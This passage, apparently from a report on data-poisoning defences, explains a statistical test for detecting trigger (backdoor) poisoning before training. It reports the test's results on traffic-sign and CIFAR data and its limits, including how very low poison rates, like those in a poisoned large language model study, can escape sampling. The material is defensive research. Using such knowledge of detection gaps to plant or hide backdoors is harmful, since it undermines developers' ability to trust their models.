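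A defender can also try to detect the attack before training. Esfandiari and colleagues study trigger attacks, assuming that the clean data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. They prove that samples from an effectively poisoned source cannot be independent of samples from the clean source, and that a statistical test can detect the violation. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Their Conformal Separability Test runs in polynomial time, whereas an earlier method with a guarantee could take exponential time.

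In their experiments, the test performed about as well as the best earlier detector. On GTSRB, a data set of traffic signs, it missed poison 1.2 percentage points more often but raised false alarms 0.4 points less often. On CIFAR it did better on both counts, by 0.5 and 0.2 points.

The guarantee requires a source that was clean at some point, so that the defender has something to compare with. A company that scraped its data from the web once, after the attack, has no such reference. Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for a live source. News, prices and slang change without any attacker, and a test that detects departures from the old distribution may flag these changes too.

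The theorem guarantees only that detection is better than guessing, perhaps only slightly. The margin depends on whether the defender's sample contains any poison. With 0.1% poison, a random sample needs about 3,000 records to have a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned record. At 0.00016%, the share in the training data of the largest language model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, it needs nearly two million documents, if poisoned documents are of typical length. Even a sample that large may contain only one poisoned document.
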